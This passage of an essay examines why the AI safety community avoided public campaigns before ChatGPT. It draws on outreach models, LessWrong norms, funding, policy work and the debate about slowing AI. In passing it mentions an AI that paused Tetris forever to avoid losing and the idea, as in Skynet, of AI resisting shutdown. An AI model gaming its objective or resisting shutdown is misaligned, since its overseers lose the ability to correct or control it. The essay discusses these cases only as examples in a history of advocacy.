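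Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, used this episode to explain why CEA had moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts, conferences and academic work. CEA wanted methods with high fidelity, meaning that most of an idea survives being passed from person to person. Vaughan judges a method by how many ideas it can carry, how much detail it allows, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker hears enough back to correct mistakes. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation does well.

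Vaughan was writing about effective altruism, but applying the model to AI safety requires only a small further inference, because the movement supplied much of the field's money and staff. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a later critique by a social media campaigner, describes the model as widely referenced among effective altruists.

The harm from a garbled message depends on what gets lost. A student who reads only the headline about Wall Street may take the job and forget the donations. But "AI might kill everyone, and its makers don't know how to control it" is short, and a voter who remembers only that has kept most of what a voter needs. The danger is that listeners will remember only that AI is powerful, which was also the concern behind the fear of speeding AI up. Vaughan's point about feedback is a good reason to test what listeners remember, although CEA mostly took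 the model as a reason to avoid large audiences.

### First impressions that last

In *How valuable is movement growth?*, the Oxford mathematician Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to think that early mistakes in outreach matter a lot. He describes each person by two quantities, awareness (how much they know about a movement) and inclination (how much they like it, or would like it if they knew more). People mostly become more aware over time. He assumes that while a movement is growing, they seldom change their opinion of it much without also learning a good deal more about it. Someone who has heard all about a movement and dislikes it is therefore hard to win back, and may turn other people against it too.

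His main example is a movement with 10,000 members that is growing by ten people a day and will eventually reach a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once, a month's growth, but would permanently put off 1 per cent of everyone who might have joined. That looks like a gain of 300 people for a loss of 100 at the movement's current size, but the loss grows to 10,000 at full size.

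Cotton-Barratt concludes that over the twenty years after the movement reaches full size, the stunt would lose more than twice as much work as it gained. By his method, if the whole growth curve moves a month earlier, the gain is the growth still to come, 990,000 people, multiplied by one-twelfth of a year, or 82,500 person-years of work. The loss is 10,000 people's work for twenty years, or 200,000 person-years.

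On the same figures, the loss overtakes the gain only after the movement has been at full size for about eight years, so the conclusion depends on having plenty of time. If advanced AI arrives before then, the stunt was a good idea. One of Cotton-Barratt's own reasons to favour publicity is that early work may be much more valuable than late work. He also warns that his model works less well if something outside the movement, such as "uptake of a new technology", drives its growth, as ChatGPT did for AI safety.

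The Centre for Effective Altruism adopted the model and lists it in *Models of Community Building* among the simple models it uses. The model was often a reason for caution. Cotton-Barratt advised effective altruists to avoid hostility and needless controversy, especially for causes that would need political support. He thought a shortage of credible work on existential risk was the main thing holding back public attention to it, so people should do some of that work first. In a foreword added in 2017, he wrote that quite a small community might be best for some problems.

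But he did not advise people to avoid newspapers. He distinguished "publicity", such as a stunt, from "advocacy", which aims to make people like the movement, and his example of advocacy was a persuasive newspaper opinion piece. In 2015 he also suggested market research into how different ways of presenting the movement affected people's willingness to join. Such research was one of the things Ras1513 found missing eight years later.

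### One group is enough

Suppose ten groups are each considering a public campaign about AI that would in fact do harm. Each group decides independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the campaign to be good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. With twenty groups, it rises to about 88 per cent.

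Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The argument dates back to at least 2013, when they made it in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other landowners could have done so and hadn't, but one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm was enough.

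In their model, each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile. With four such people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

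These results depend on two assumptions that only partly fit public outreach. The first is that the groups' errors are independent. If all ten groups read the same blogs and make the same mistakes, they behave more like one group, and the chance of a harmful campaign falls back towards 10 per cent. The second is that one actor is enough to do the damage. This is true of publishing instructions for making a virus, which nobody can take back, but a clumsy advertising campaign competes with other news, and other people can answer it.

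Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that a rule of restraint can let a community's most worried member block a campaign that would do good. If each of the ten groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking such a campaign harmful, and any one of them can block it, the chance that at least one does is again 65 per cent.

A vote does much better than either. If six of the ten groups have to approve, a harmful campaign goes ahead about once in 6,800 cases, and a good one is blocked about once in 600. The paper similarly recommends that people first share their reasons, then perhaps vote, and if they can't do either, try to guess how a vote would go. People who cannot communicate can set a higher bar for acting rather than give up on it. This is not advice to stay silent, and a few hundred people who mostly knew each other could easily have discussed public outreach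 this way.

Agreement among researchers would have helped less if they all agreed for the same reasons. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion from one guru. Anything the guru dislikes then counts as unilateral, even if the other 10 per cent reached the opposite view independently. In AI safety, a handful of writers greatly influenced what everyone else thought, though the field was not as bad as this example.

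The essay, which was online by January 2021, complains that people on LessWrong bring up the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting, though it doesn't mention publicity about AI. It also makes good use of a doubt that Bostrom and colleagues raise about their own rule. If everyone in history had followed the rule, Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, because most colleagues with the same access would have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse may still be real, since other pressures to conform may have held people back too much in the past. They accept that their rule would make things worse in a group that already leans against acting alone. By the late 2010s the AI safety community already leaned against acting alone on public campaigns, so it needed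 the rule less than most groups did.

### Politics and rhetoric on LessWrong

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, published on 18 February 2007, Yudkowsky argues that people treat politics as war because they evolved in small groups where losing a political argument could get them killed. "Arguments are soldiers", he writes, meaning that people feel they have to support every argument on their own side and attack every one on the other. He complains about a standard puzzle in AI textbooks, which asks whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist given that he was both a Quaker and a Republican. He objects that the puzzle might make a Republican student feel unwelcome and would start everyone else thinking about Nixon.

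His advice was narrow. People who want to teach a point about reasoning should avoid examples from current politics, and should use Louis XVI if they need a political one. He called politics an important subject to reason about and added, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical". The title became much better known than this qualification, an example of what Vaughan later described. By 2012 somebody had written a reply called "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer".

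The best-known argument for distrusting rhetoric is Scott Alexander's March 2017 essay "Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons". LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes the central passage, where he says logical debate has an advantage over narrative, rhetoric and violence because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. A moving speech works equally well for true and false claims, while a proof works only for true ones, at least if the audience is fair-minded and follows it. Alexander wrote that people who rely on methods that work for everybody can at best hope to "win by coincidence".

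This is a good reason for a community to prefer debate when it is trying to find the truth, but it is less helpful once other people are using rhetoric anyway. A company that wants to sell AI will advertise it whether or not its critics do, and television viewers seldom have the conditions that Alexander requires. A message can also persuade without being either a proof or manipulative. Tegmark's reply that humans control tigers by being smarter is short, memorable and true, and it would not help someone arguing the opposite.

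Still, many people in the field felt uncomfortable with anything that resembled salesmanship. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a writer who has done academic research on cognitive biases admits to having read only a little about persuasion because learning it "has always seemed dishonest", and now considers this largely an emotional hang-up. Robert Miles, one of the field's best communicators, carried a sign saying only "Careful Now" at a protest in September 2023. In jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, he says he wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. It felt almost dishonest to him to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse.

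Elmore, who organises protests for a pause in AI development, replied that a slogan can omit detail without being false. People who see a "Pause AI" sign learn that some people think AI is dangerous and that stopping is an option, even if they don't form a view on exactly how to do it. Miles accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but was still unsure whether campaigning for one would help. Both sources date from after ChatGPT's release, so they are better evidence of a lasting temperament than of what anyone decided in 2015.

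People in the field also disliked being associated with killer robots. Yudkowsky had complained as early as 2007 that people responded to talk of advanced AI by citing *The Terminator* as if it were evidence. In the film, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war, and sends armed metal skeletons after the survivors. People in the field spent years explaining that they instead feared a very competent machine with the wrong goal, which could do harm without hatred or a body.

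They also feared that AI would become a partisan issue. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites climate change, where about half the public became substantially more sceptical while the evidence and expert opinion were converging. The post suggests that people adopt the beliefs of those around them because agreement brings social rewards. If one party had taken up AI risk in 2015, the other might have decided that it was nonsense. This worry has some merit, but staying quiet does not stop a subject from becoming partisan once it reaches the news. A better precaution would have been to recruit a few respected spokespeople from each party beforehand. The post, written in the months after ChatGPT's release, argues that opinions about AI did not yet follow party lines and urges people to speak up before that changed.

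### Twenty thousand dollars for short arguments

In spring 2022, the Center for AI Safety tested how much persuasion LessWrong users would tolerate by announcing the *AI Safety Arguments Competition*, with $20,000 to be split among some 20 to 40 winners. Entrants could submit paragraphs of any length or one-liners of at most 25 words, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. The organisers planned to try the arguments out on each audience and use them in later outreach. They would judge entries on soundness as well as effectiveness, and one of the rules was "Arguments must not be misleading".

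Entrants posted their arguments as comments. One described an AI that learned to play Tetris and, when it was about to lose, paused the game permanently. Another, meant for people in cryptocurrency, responded to those who asked why nobody could just switch off a dangerous AI by asking why nobody could switch off bitcoin. Other entries were weaker. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* adapted an Eminem lyric about having only one shot. One commenter had GPT-3 write a list of one-liners and thought they were decent.

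The first objection came from a commenter named John, who called the contest "epistemically absolutely awful". He objected that it paid for arguments designed to convince people rather than to be true, that it paid for only one side, and that it asked for one-liners. He said it might be worth doing anyway, "but man, it feels so wrong having this on LessWrong". He later explained that he did not want to ban such contests, but wanted them to carry enough mild stigma that people would run them only when they were clearly worthwhile.

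The moderators had put the announcement on the site's front page. After reading the objection, they moved the announcement to the less prominent section for personal posts, because front-page posts are supposed to "explain not persuade". John did not take this to mean that the moderators thought the contest would do more harm than good.

Some people defended the contest. One asked whether posting it on LessWrong wasn't the rational thing to do if the world was literally ending and political persuasion might help save it. Another pointed out that most movements employ people full time to write slogans. A critic replied that "everyone does it" would justify many bad things. Others suggested improvements, such as giving half the money to arguments against worrying about AI. One organiser promised to discuss opening the contest to both sides, though someone else thought it absurd to pay for the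 other side's slogans.

One participant proposed scoring arguments by how far they raised people's concern on a five-point scale. Another made the best suggestion, which was to give listeners a multiple-choice test of whether they could now predict what someone worried about AI would say. An argument that frightened people without explaining anything would score well on the first test and badly on the second. The multiple-choice test would have met most of John's objection with little effort, and it would have produced the sort of evidence about public messages that the field lacked.

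The results came out on 4 August. The Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* reports more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers helped choose the best tenth, which the staff reviewed and fact-checked. The center did not mention testing any entries on policymakers, executives or researchers. Because broad outreach could do harm, it asked anyone planning to use the arguments in public to get in touch first, so even the organizers were fairly cautious about addressing the general public.

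It also offered another $20,000, in prizes of $2,000, for longer explanations that somebody with no background could follow. A commenter estimated that a really good one might take more than 100 hours, which would pay less than $20 an hour. The offer ran until 31 December, and ChatGPT came out a month before it closed.

In July 2023, a member of the team wrote in reply to a question from Ras1513 that the contest had been less useful than hoped because nearly all the entries were "not very good", although some of the ideas and anecdotes had appeared in other work. The organiser thought it fair for a research site to have norms against advocacy, but said the dispute had a "chilling effect" that discouraged would-be advocates, whose work many LessWrong members had since come to see as necessary.

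This is one participant's impression, and the contest still drew more than 800 entries. If people did give up on advocacy, the evidence would be projects that nobody started, which are hard to count. The entries may also have been poor because the center was asking amateurs, many of them researchers, to do a copywriter's job for a small chance at a few hundred dollars. The episode does show that in 2022, months before the public took an interest, some of the most committed people in the field found a modest attempt to prepare short, truthful arguments slightly disreputable.

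### Was the public right about Skynet?

A participant in the 2023 discussion more bluntly attributed this caution to condescension. Nearly everyone this person talked to outside the field thought it obvious that nobody should build a godlike AI, because they had seen *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The participant said the community had spent years explaining why the films were wrong, when it could have told these people, "Yes, Skynet is actually happening, please help us stop this."

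The films wrongly show machines that hate people, fight with guns and leave enough survivors for a resistance movement. The last error is probably the worst, because it suggests that people could lose control of such a machine and still win. But Skynet is a very capable system that escapes its makers' control and attacks when they try to switch it off. Miles had spent years making videos explaining why a real AI might resist being switched off. Someone who believed in Skynet was closer to the field's view than someone who had never thought about AI, and much closer than the experts who dismissed the subject.

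Avoiding the Terminator comparison did not get rid of it either. Journalists illustrated their articles with armed robots whatever Tegmark and others said, usually with nobody explaining which parts to ignore. A spokesperson could have accepted the comparison and corrected it in two sentences.

The Skynet proposal was a reply to someone who had quoted the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling's remark in Newsweek that a thousand novels and killer robot films had "scarcely slowed anybody down". That is a reason to doubt that the comparison would have achieved much, though the films were entertainment and did not ask anyone to do anything. The stronger defence of the community's caution is that its members were mostly thinking of experts rather than the public. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes its author's repeated amazement at how easily laypeople accepted the danger and how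 stubbornly experts in machine learning and cognitive science resisted it. Opening with Skynet might have worked well with a television audience, but it would have confirmed the suspicions many of those experts already had about the people warning them.

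## Why did they court researchers, companies and officials instead?

In the mid-2010s, only a few dozen people seemed likely to direct the building of very advanced AI, and perhaps a few hundred more might fund or regulate it. Many in the AI safety community concluded that they should talk to these people. Persuading a million voters would take years and a large staff, and the voters would still need a politician who cared. One good conference might be enough to persuade the head of a laboratory, and if it wasn't, someone sympathetic might get a job working close to them.

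AI researchers were hard to persuade. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what you would feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

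The best-known attempt to get past this was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues published in June 2016. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to cross the room faster, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess. A sceptic could work on preventing either problem without believing in superintelligence, much as a mathematician could work on MIRI's problems. "Concrete Problems" mentions superintelligence mainly to explain that people could discuss accidents without invoking such extreme scenarios.

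This made the subject respectable, but it also taught researchers to explain their work without mentioning what they feared most. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reports that Richard Ngo now considers the push to work within the concepts of machine learning "a significant mistake", one that he and Open Philanthropy both made. He thinks the community gave up clear thinking about AGI to fit in, but the post argues that there was little else to offer, since the field's own way of thinking was very hard to pass on before experiments could support it. Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory, was still unconvinced in 2024.

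### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, favoured insiders in its grants. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky published its case for making AI risk a priority. He wanted to fund technical research and work on strategy and policy, and to bring more talented people into both. His priorities did not include a campaign to alert the public.

| Year | Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|---|
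| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | about $5.6 million over five years |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years |
| 2020 | MIRI | about $7.7 million over two years |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell's centre eleven times as much as it gave MIRI, hoping that a centre at a leading university would establish safety as an academic field. It was much less impressed by MIRI, whose recent papers its advisers had compared to one to three years' work by a bright graduate student without a supervisor. MIRI had set out to ignore mainstream opinion, but Open Philanthropy increased its funding for MIRI in 2017 partly because an eminent machine learning researcher had praised one of the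 institute's newer results.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is the clearest case of paying for access. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the grant would fund. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. OpenAI already had pledges of $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy could reason that its grant would not change the company's pace much.

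Fowler disputes this in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*. He cites OpenAI's 2017 spending on cloud computing, which was $7.9 million, or a quarter of its expenses. That puts its total expenses at around $32 million, and $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy would have covered nearly a third of them. The grant was therefore large compared with what OpenAI was spending, and donors' pledges were not cash in hand. A commenter on Fowler's post also points to a remark in the grant write-up that general support for OpenAI would probably be "beneficial on its own". The commenter suggests that the funder either thought it good for OpenAI to go faster or was being polite to a grantee.

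Fowler lists other things the money could have bought, including MIRI's entire budget for about ten years at its 2017 level, or Super Bowl advertisements about AI safety. Thirty seconds of airtime cost roughly $5 million that year, so the grant would have paid for about six advertisements. These weren't a very attractive alternative, because nobody had tested what they should say and a worried viewer would have had nothing to do next. But the grant could also have funded a press office of ten people, each paid $100,000 a year, for thirty years, and one per cent of it would have paid for a lot of message testing.

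The funder was also less alarmed than MIRI was. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2021 the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

- People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost: 65 per cent.
- They have strong incentives to build it: 80 per cent.
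- Making it safe is much harder than making something that merely looks attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65 per cent.
- The problem grows until people lose power permanently: 40 per cent.
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 per cent.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. Six steps at 90 per cent each would give 53 per cent, so the result is very sensitive to the probability given to each step. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, written from MIRI's side, calls the method a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy", the mistake of making an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough uncertain stages. (Carlsmith later raised his figure to more than 10 per cent.) The post recalls Open Philanthropy staff explaining in person that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on the outlook represented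 by the 5 per cent estimate and Ajeya Cotra's median date of about 2050.

That is one side's memory of a conversation, and estimates from 2020 and 2021 cannot explain grants made in 2016 and 2017. In 2020, Open Philanthropy also made its largest grant to MIRI up to that point. The estimates do help explain why the funder felt no need to raise a public alarm just before ChatGPT.

### Oxford and Washington

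Ras1513 had overlooked a substantial amount of policy work. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2013 to 2022 as the years when the field became mainstream and separated from transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. It lists eight new organisations from the period, nearly all of which dealt mainly with researchers or officials.

Jason Matheny's career is an example of this separation. In 2007 he published an academic paper called "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction". By 2015 he was running IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In January 2019 he opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its analysts wrote about computer chips, Chinese technology policy and visas for scientists. When they covered AI safety, they mostly wrote about "accidents", such as a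 system failing in conditions its designers had not foreseen. A congressional aide could have read CSET's work for a year without seeing human extinction discussed.

The work had practical results. CSET's analysts argued that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of the equipment for making advanced chips, and some of them went on to government jobs. On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on sales of this equipment and advanced AI chips to China, mainly on military grounds. Controls on computing power are also among the few tools a government would need to slow AI down. Some people in the field had therefore helped to prepare a policy after all, though they couldn't easily have said in public that they favored it partly for that reason.

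Policy work could also help speed up AI development. *What just happened?* mentions Remco Zwetsloot and other safety advocates in Washington who tried to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. Ngo sees this as an example of people worried about AI finding reasons to speed up nearly everything that goes into it.

At Oxford, Allan Dafoe led a group within FHI that studied how governments and companies might manage advanced AI. In August 2018 he published a long research agenda, with questions on arms races, international agreements and the distribution of wealth. The group became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. By then, AI companies were hiring its staff. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had helped build the group, went to OpenAI.

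In 2021, Open Philanthropy began recruiting for a technology policy fellowship that paid for people to work in Washington for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, continued this approach by placing fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. These programmes resembled Ras1513's proposal to put a generation of people into key policy posts, but they started late and with a few dozen people. When Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, they could hire from this pool. Leung became chief technology officer of the British institute, and Christiano later became head of safety at the American one.

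Policy work required discretion. A congressional fellow works for a member of Congress and can't run a public campaign at the same time. An analyst who opened a meeting in 2019 by talking about human extinction might not have got a second one. Discretion also made the work nearly invisible, because officials rarely thank the adviser who drafted a paragraph, and the adviser can't easily claim credit for it. This work was good preparation for policy, but people who had spent years learning to avoid the word "extinction" were badly placed to explain it on television when the rest of the country suddenly started using it.

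### What insiders could say

Companies sometimes put the pressure to sound moderate into written rules. A commenter on *What just happened?*, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, recalls that the aim was to attract favourable attention or none. Researchers asked about existential risk were supposed to call such talk unhelpful alarmism from science fiction, say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design", and move on to health or the climate. Causing controversy led to a stern email or a meeting. Staff had to lobby for months to get the rule loosened.

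Shane Legg had been giving talks about this danger before he helped found DeepMind. The commenter blames middle managers rather than the people at the top, because the managers did not know enough to see that AGI might come soon. This is one person's recollection, but it makes the commenter's own department look bad. If it is accurate, the community had helped fund and staff a company whose press office then taught researchers to dismiss the community's main worry.

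OpenAI seems to have been freer at first. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure. Transformer dates the clampdown at both companies to about 2022. A former OpenAI employee who asked for anonymity said that afterwards an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts, and that claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its dangers. People stopped starting projects they did not expect to be able to publish. The restrictions would have mattered a great deal in 2023, but they came too late to explain why nobody at OpenAI had been warning the public in 2019.

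People who left OpenAI were not always free to speak about it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been making departing staff promise never to criticise it by threatening to take away shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand within days. A commenter on Fowler's post guessed that well-known former employees had signed such promises, and worried that funders might have misjudged OpenAI for years as a result.

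Most of the restraint was not required by contract. Ngo searched for critical public statements that Christiano had made about OpenAI while working there and found none, only an endorsement of its safety team. He acknowledges that hardly anyone criticises an employer in public, and that he did no better himself. But he complains that outsiders took Christiano's presence as a sign that OpenAI's plans were sound, and that nothing Christiano said in public corrected them. Safety researchers who joined a company to influence it thus also made it look more credible, whether or not they succeeded.

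Grantees also had reasons to be careful. From 2017 to 2021, OpenAI's board included the likeliest donor to any charity that might have denounced the company. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, then both at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. A grantee could infer that denouncing OpenAI might put its funding at risk, even if nobody threatened it. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, finds similar ties across the field today and reports that most of its sources think people handle them in good faith.

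In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo writes about a more recent dispute that he will keep speaking his mind, but that doing so is riskier for people who are younger and have less money. Jan Kulveit argues in his reply to *What just happened?* that people listened to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and became one of its best-known critics, because he had worked there. He thinks an equally honest researcher who had refused to join would have had trouble getting noticed. So even someone who wanted to warn the public had a reason to work for an AI company first and keep fairly quiet while there.

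### Two accounts by outsiders

Two academic works are more critical of this discretion. In a 2023 discussion paper for the University of Antwerp, Mollie Gleiberman argues that effective altruism always talked to the general public and new recruits about malaria nets and global poverty, while the core of the movement cared most about AI and other existential risks. Her evidence is a large collection of the movement's own writings, including discussions among leading members about which causes make a good introduction.

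The writings show that people thought hard about what to tell newcomers. They are weaker evidence of concealment, because anybody could read most of them, and Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as hidden in plain sight. A movement with several causes will also tend to lead with the one that is easiest to explain. But if she is right, the community had the skill to prepare a public message and used it to talk about poverty, which counts against the claim that it had no talent for communication.

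Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" in the journal First Monday in 2024. They concluded that the movement's online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforced one another. A student might find the subject on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, win a prize from a donor in the movement and then do research that other members cited. Members then took their assumptions into companies, universities and policy organisations.

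This account fits the grants and careers described above, and it suggests why public outreach seemed unnecessary to people in the field, which was growing quickly without it. However, the study covers how the community recruited and produced knowledge, not what it decided against doing. A close-knit network can also be right, as with climate scientists, who train one another's students and cite one another's papers too.

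### What access bought

In May 2023, a commenter on *What just happened?* made the best argument for courting insiders. If everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the companies, the commenter argued, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have worked on it, but without any senior people who took the danger seriously. Nobody would have had quotations from chief executives to show a senator, and anybody who went to Congress would have looked like "a total outsider". The extinction statement made news because of who signed it, and several signatories had been hearing the argument privately for a decade. On the other hand, the two most distinguished signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, changed their minds largely after seeing how capable the new models were.

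It is harder to show that access changed what the companies did. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and so is one of the people Ngo criticises, defends his research in a reply. But he thinks there is currently little reason to join a company for political leverage inside it, and he expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the work. He says Anthropic's leaders have generally listened to good arguments in his experience, but admits that if they have fooled him, they could probably fool others.

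*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that if safety-minded employees need half the staff to win a dispute inside a company and have only a twentieth, having the right opinions won't help them. Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. One of the directors who dismissed him was Helen Toner of CSET, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. The directors had the legal power to do it, but they told the public almost nothing beyond the charge that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

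The same post lists only two victories for the safety side in OpenAI's many internal struggles: Musk's departure in 2018 and a 2025 compromise in which OpenAI's non-profit parent gave up direct management of the company but kept a special right to overrule it on safety and security. Before the compromise, former employees, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups had campaigned publicly for months, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had taken an interest.

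## Why was no policy demand ready?

Before 2023, someone newly convinced that AI might kill everyone had no definite demand to make of a politician, unlike the people who campaigned over OpenAI's structure in 2025, who wanted the non-profit to stay in control. The obvious demand was to slow AI development, but much of the AI safety community had dismissed that idea without examining it closely.

### An idea people avoided

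On 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts published "Let's think about slowing down AI" by Katja Grace, who runs the group. It opens with a mock conversation in which some people propose to build a godlike, perfectly good AI before anybody builds a bad one. They work on it for a decade and a half, then give up. When somebody suggests trying to stop the bad one instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they may be arrogant but they "aren't delusional".

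Grace's serious complaint was that people applied a double standard. They worked extremely hard on enormous problems in technical research, but treated a difficulty in slowing AI down as a reason to drop the subject. She granted that many avoided speeding AI up, and that some hoped to coordinate a slowdown later, when a dangerous system was nearly ready. Hardly anyone she knew considered working to slow AI down immediately, though she stressed that she had seen only her own corner of the community. She had been arguing about this for months, so her complaint was not a reaction to ChatGPT. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* describes a similar memory, that people mostly thought slowing AI down was "impossible or undesirable", partly for good reasons.

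Some doubted that slowing AI progress would make the world safer. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that advanced AI could help people deal with other catastrophic risks, so if the world survived its arrival, getting it sooner would shorten people's exposure to the others. Grace also suspected that some people had motives they were less keen to defend, such as hoping AI would let them live for centuries and not wanting to die just before it arrived, or hating to be on the same side as the Luddites.

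She thought the phrase "slow down AI" made people imagine sabotage or terrorism. Her own suggestions were much milder and included persuading funders and chip makers to stop helping, organising researchers who already thought their work might kill everyone, and setting up a journal that would certify a result without publishing it. Leo Szilard and other physicists had arranged something similar to keep nuclear research from Germany.

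### Technologies that people held back

Many of the people Grace argued with thought an AI slowdown was infeasible because they believed somebody always builds a valuable technology eventually. In reply, she listed technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country tries to improve its citizens genetically, although no international agreement forbids it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

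She describes one case at more length in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview from spring 2023. In the early 1970s, biologists were putting cancer-causing genes into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, until someone pointed out that E. coli spreads from person to person. Scientists halted this kind of work in 1974, over the objections of many colleagues. At the Asilomar conference the next year, they agreed on precautions for each class of experiment and ruled some out.

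Her examples refute the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, but they are weaker evidence about military technology. She lists nuclear weapons with a question mark, and nine countries have them. The strep A ban also looks like a mistake, so it supports her point that people often slow things down, but it does little to show that they should. In the interview she adds that slowing a technology is probably easier before particular people stand to make a lot of money from it within a year. If so, the best time to campaign for a slowdown was well before 2022, but the community was not considering one then.

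Yudkowsky thought slowing AI development was futile for a different reason. In 2022 he wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that an extra year would be valuable because researchers would get more work done, governments might change, and public opinion can move very fast, as it did in February 2020. She also doubted that the delay would be only a year, because regulation and public distaste often delay things by much more than a year or two.

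### Would rivals race ahead?

Others told Grace that if the United States or the more careful companies slowed down, China or a careless company would win. She answered with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build, at a cost of 1. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has, worth 10. This is an ordinary arms race, and each player does better by building whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything. The average results for one player are:

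| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

For example, a player who builds alone has an even chance of gaining 9 (the rival's 10, minus the cost) or losing 11, for an average loss of 1. Each player's best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. Both are better off if neither builds, and neither has a reason to build as long as each trusts the other not to.

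With her numbers, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and copy the rival in between. But in her game, extinction is no worse than losing the race. If the penalty for extinction is 100 instead of 10, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes about 8 per cent. The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent, so a player who is sure the rival will build should still usually build too.

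The game shows that the argument "they will race, so we must" depends on what the other side believes, and that persuading the other side of the danger changes whether racing makes sense. A community that expected a race therefore had good reason to prepare a case for Chinese officials as well as American ones. The game doesn't show that a government should stop while its rivals carry on, and Grace admits that she made up the numbers. In the interview, though, she wonders whether America should slow down by itself, since China might take such a sacrifice as proof that the Americans were truly afraid.

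### Clumsy governments and offended researchers

Another objection was that regulators did not understand advanced AI and would write the wrong rules. Grace answered that stopping something takes much less understanding than making it work. Regulators often slow down industries they don't understand, usually without meaning to, and the public hampered genetic engineering without knowing how it works.

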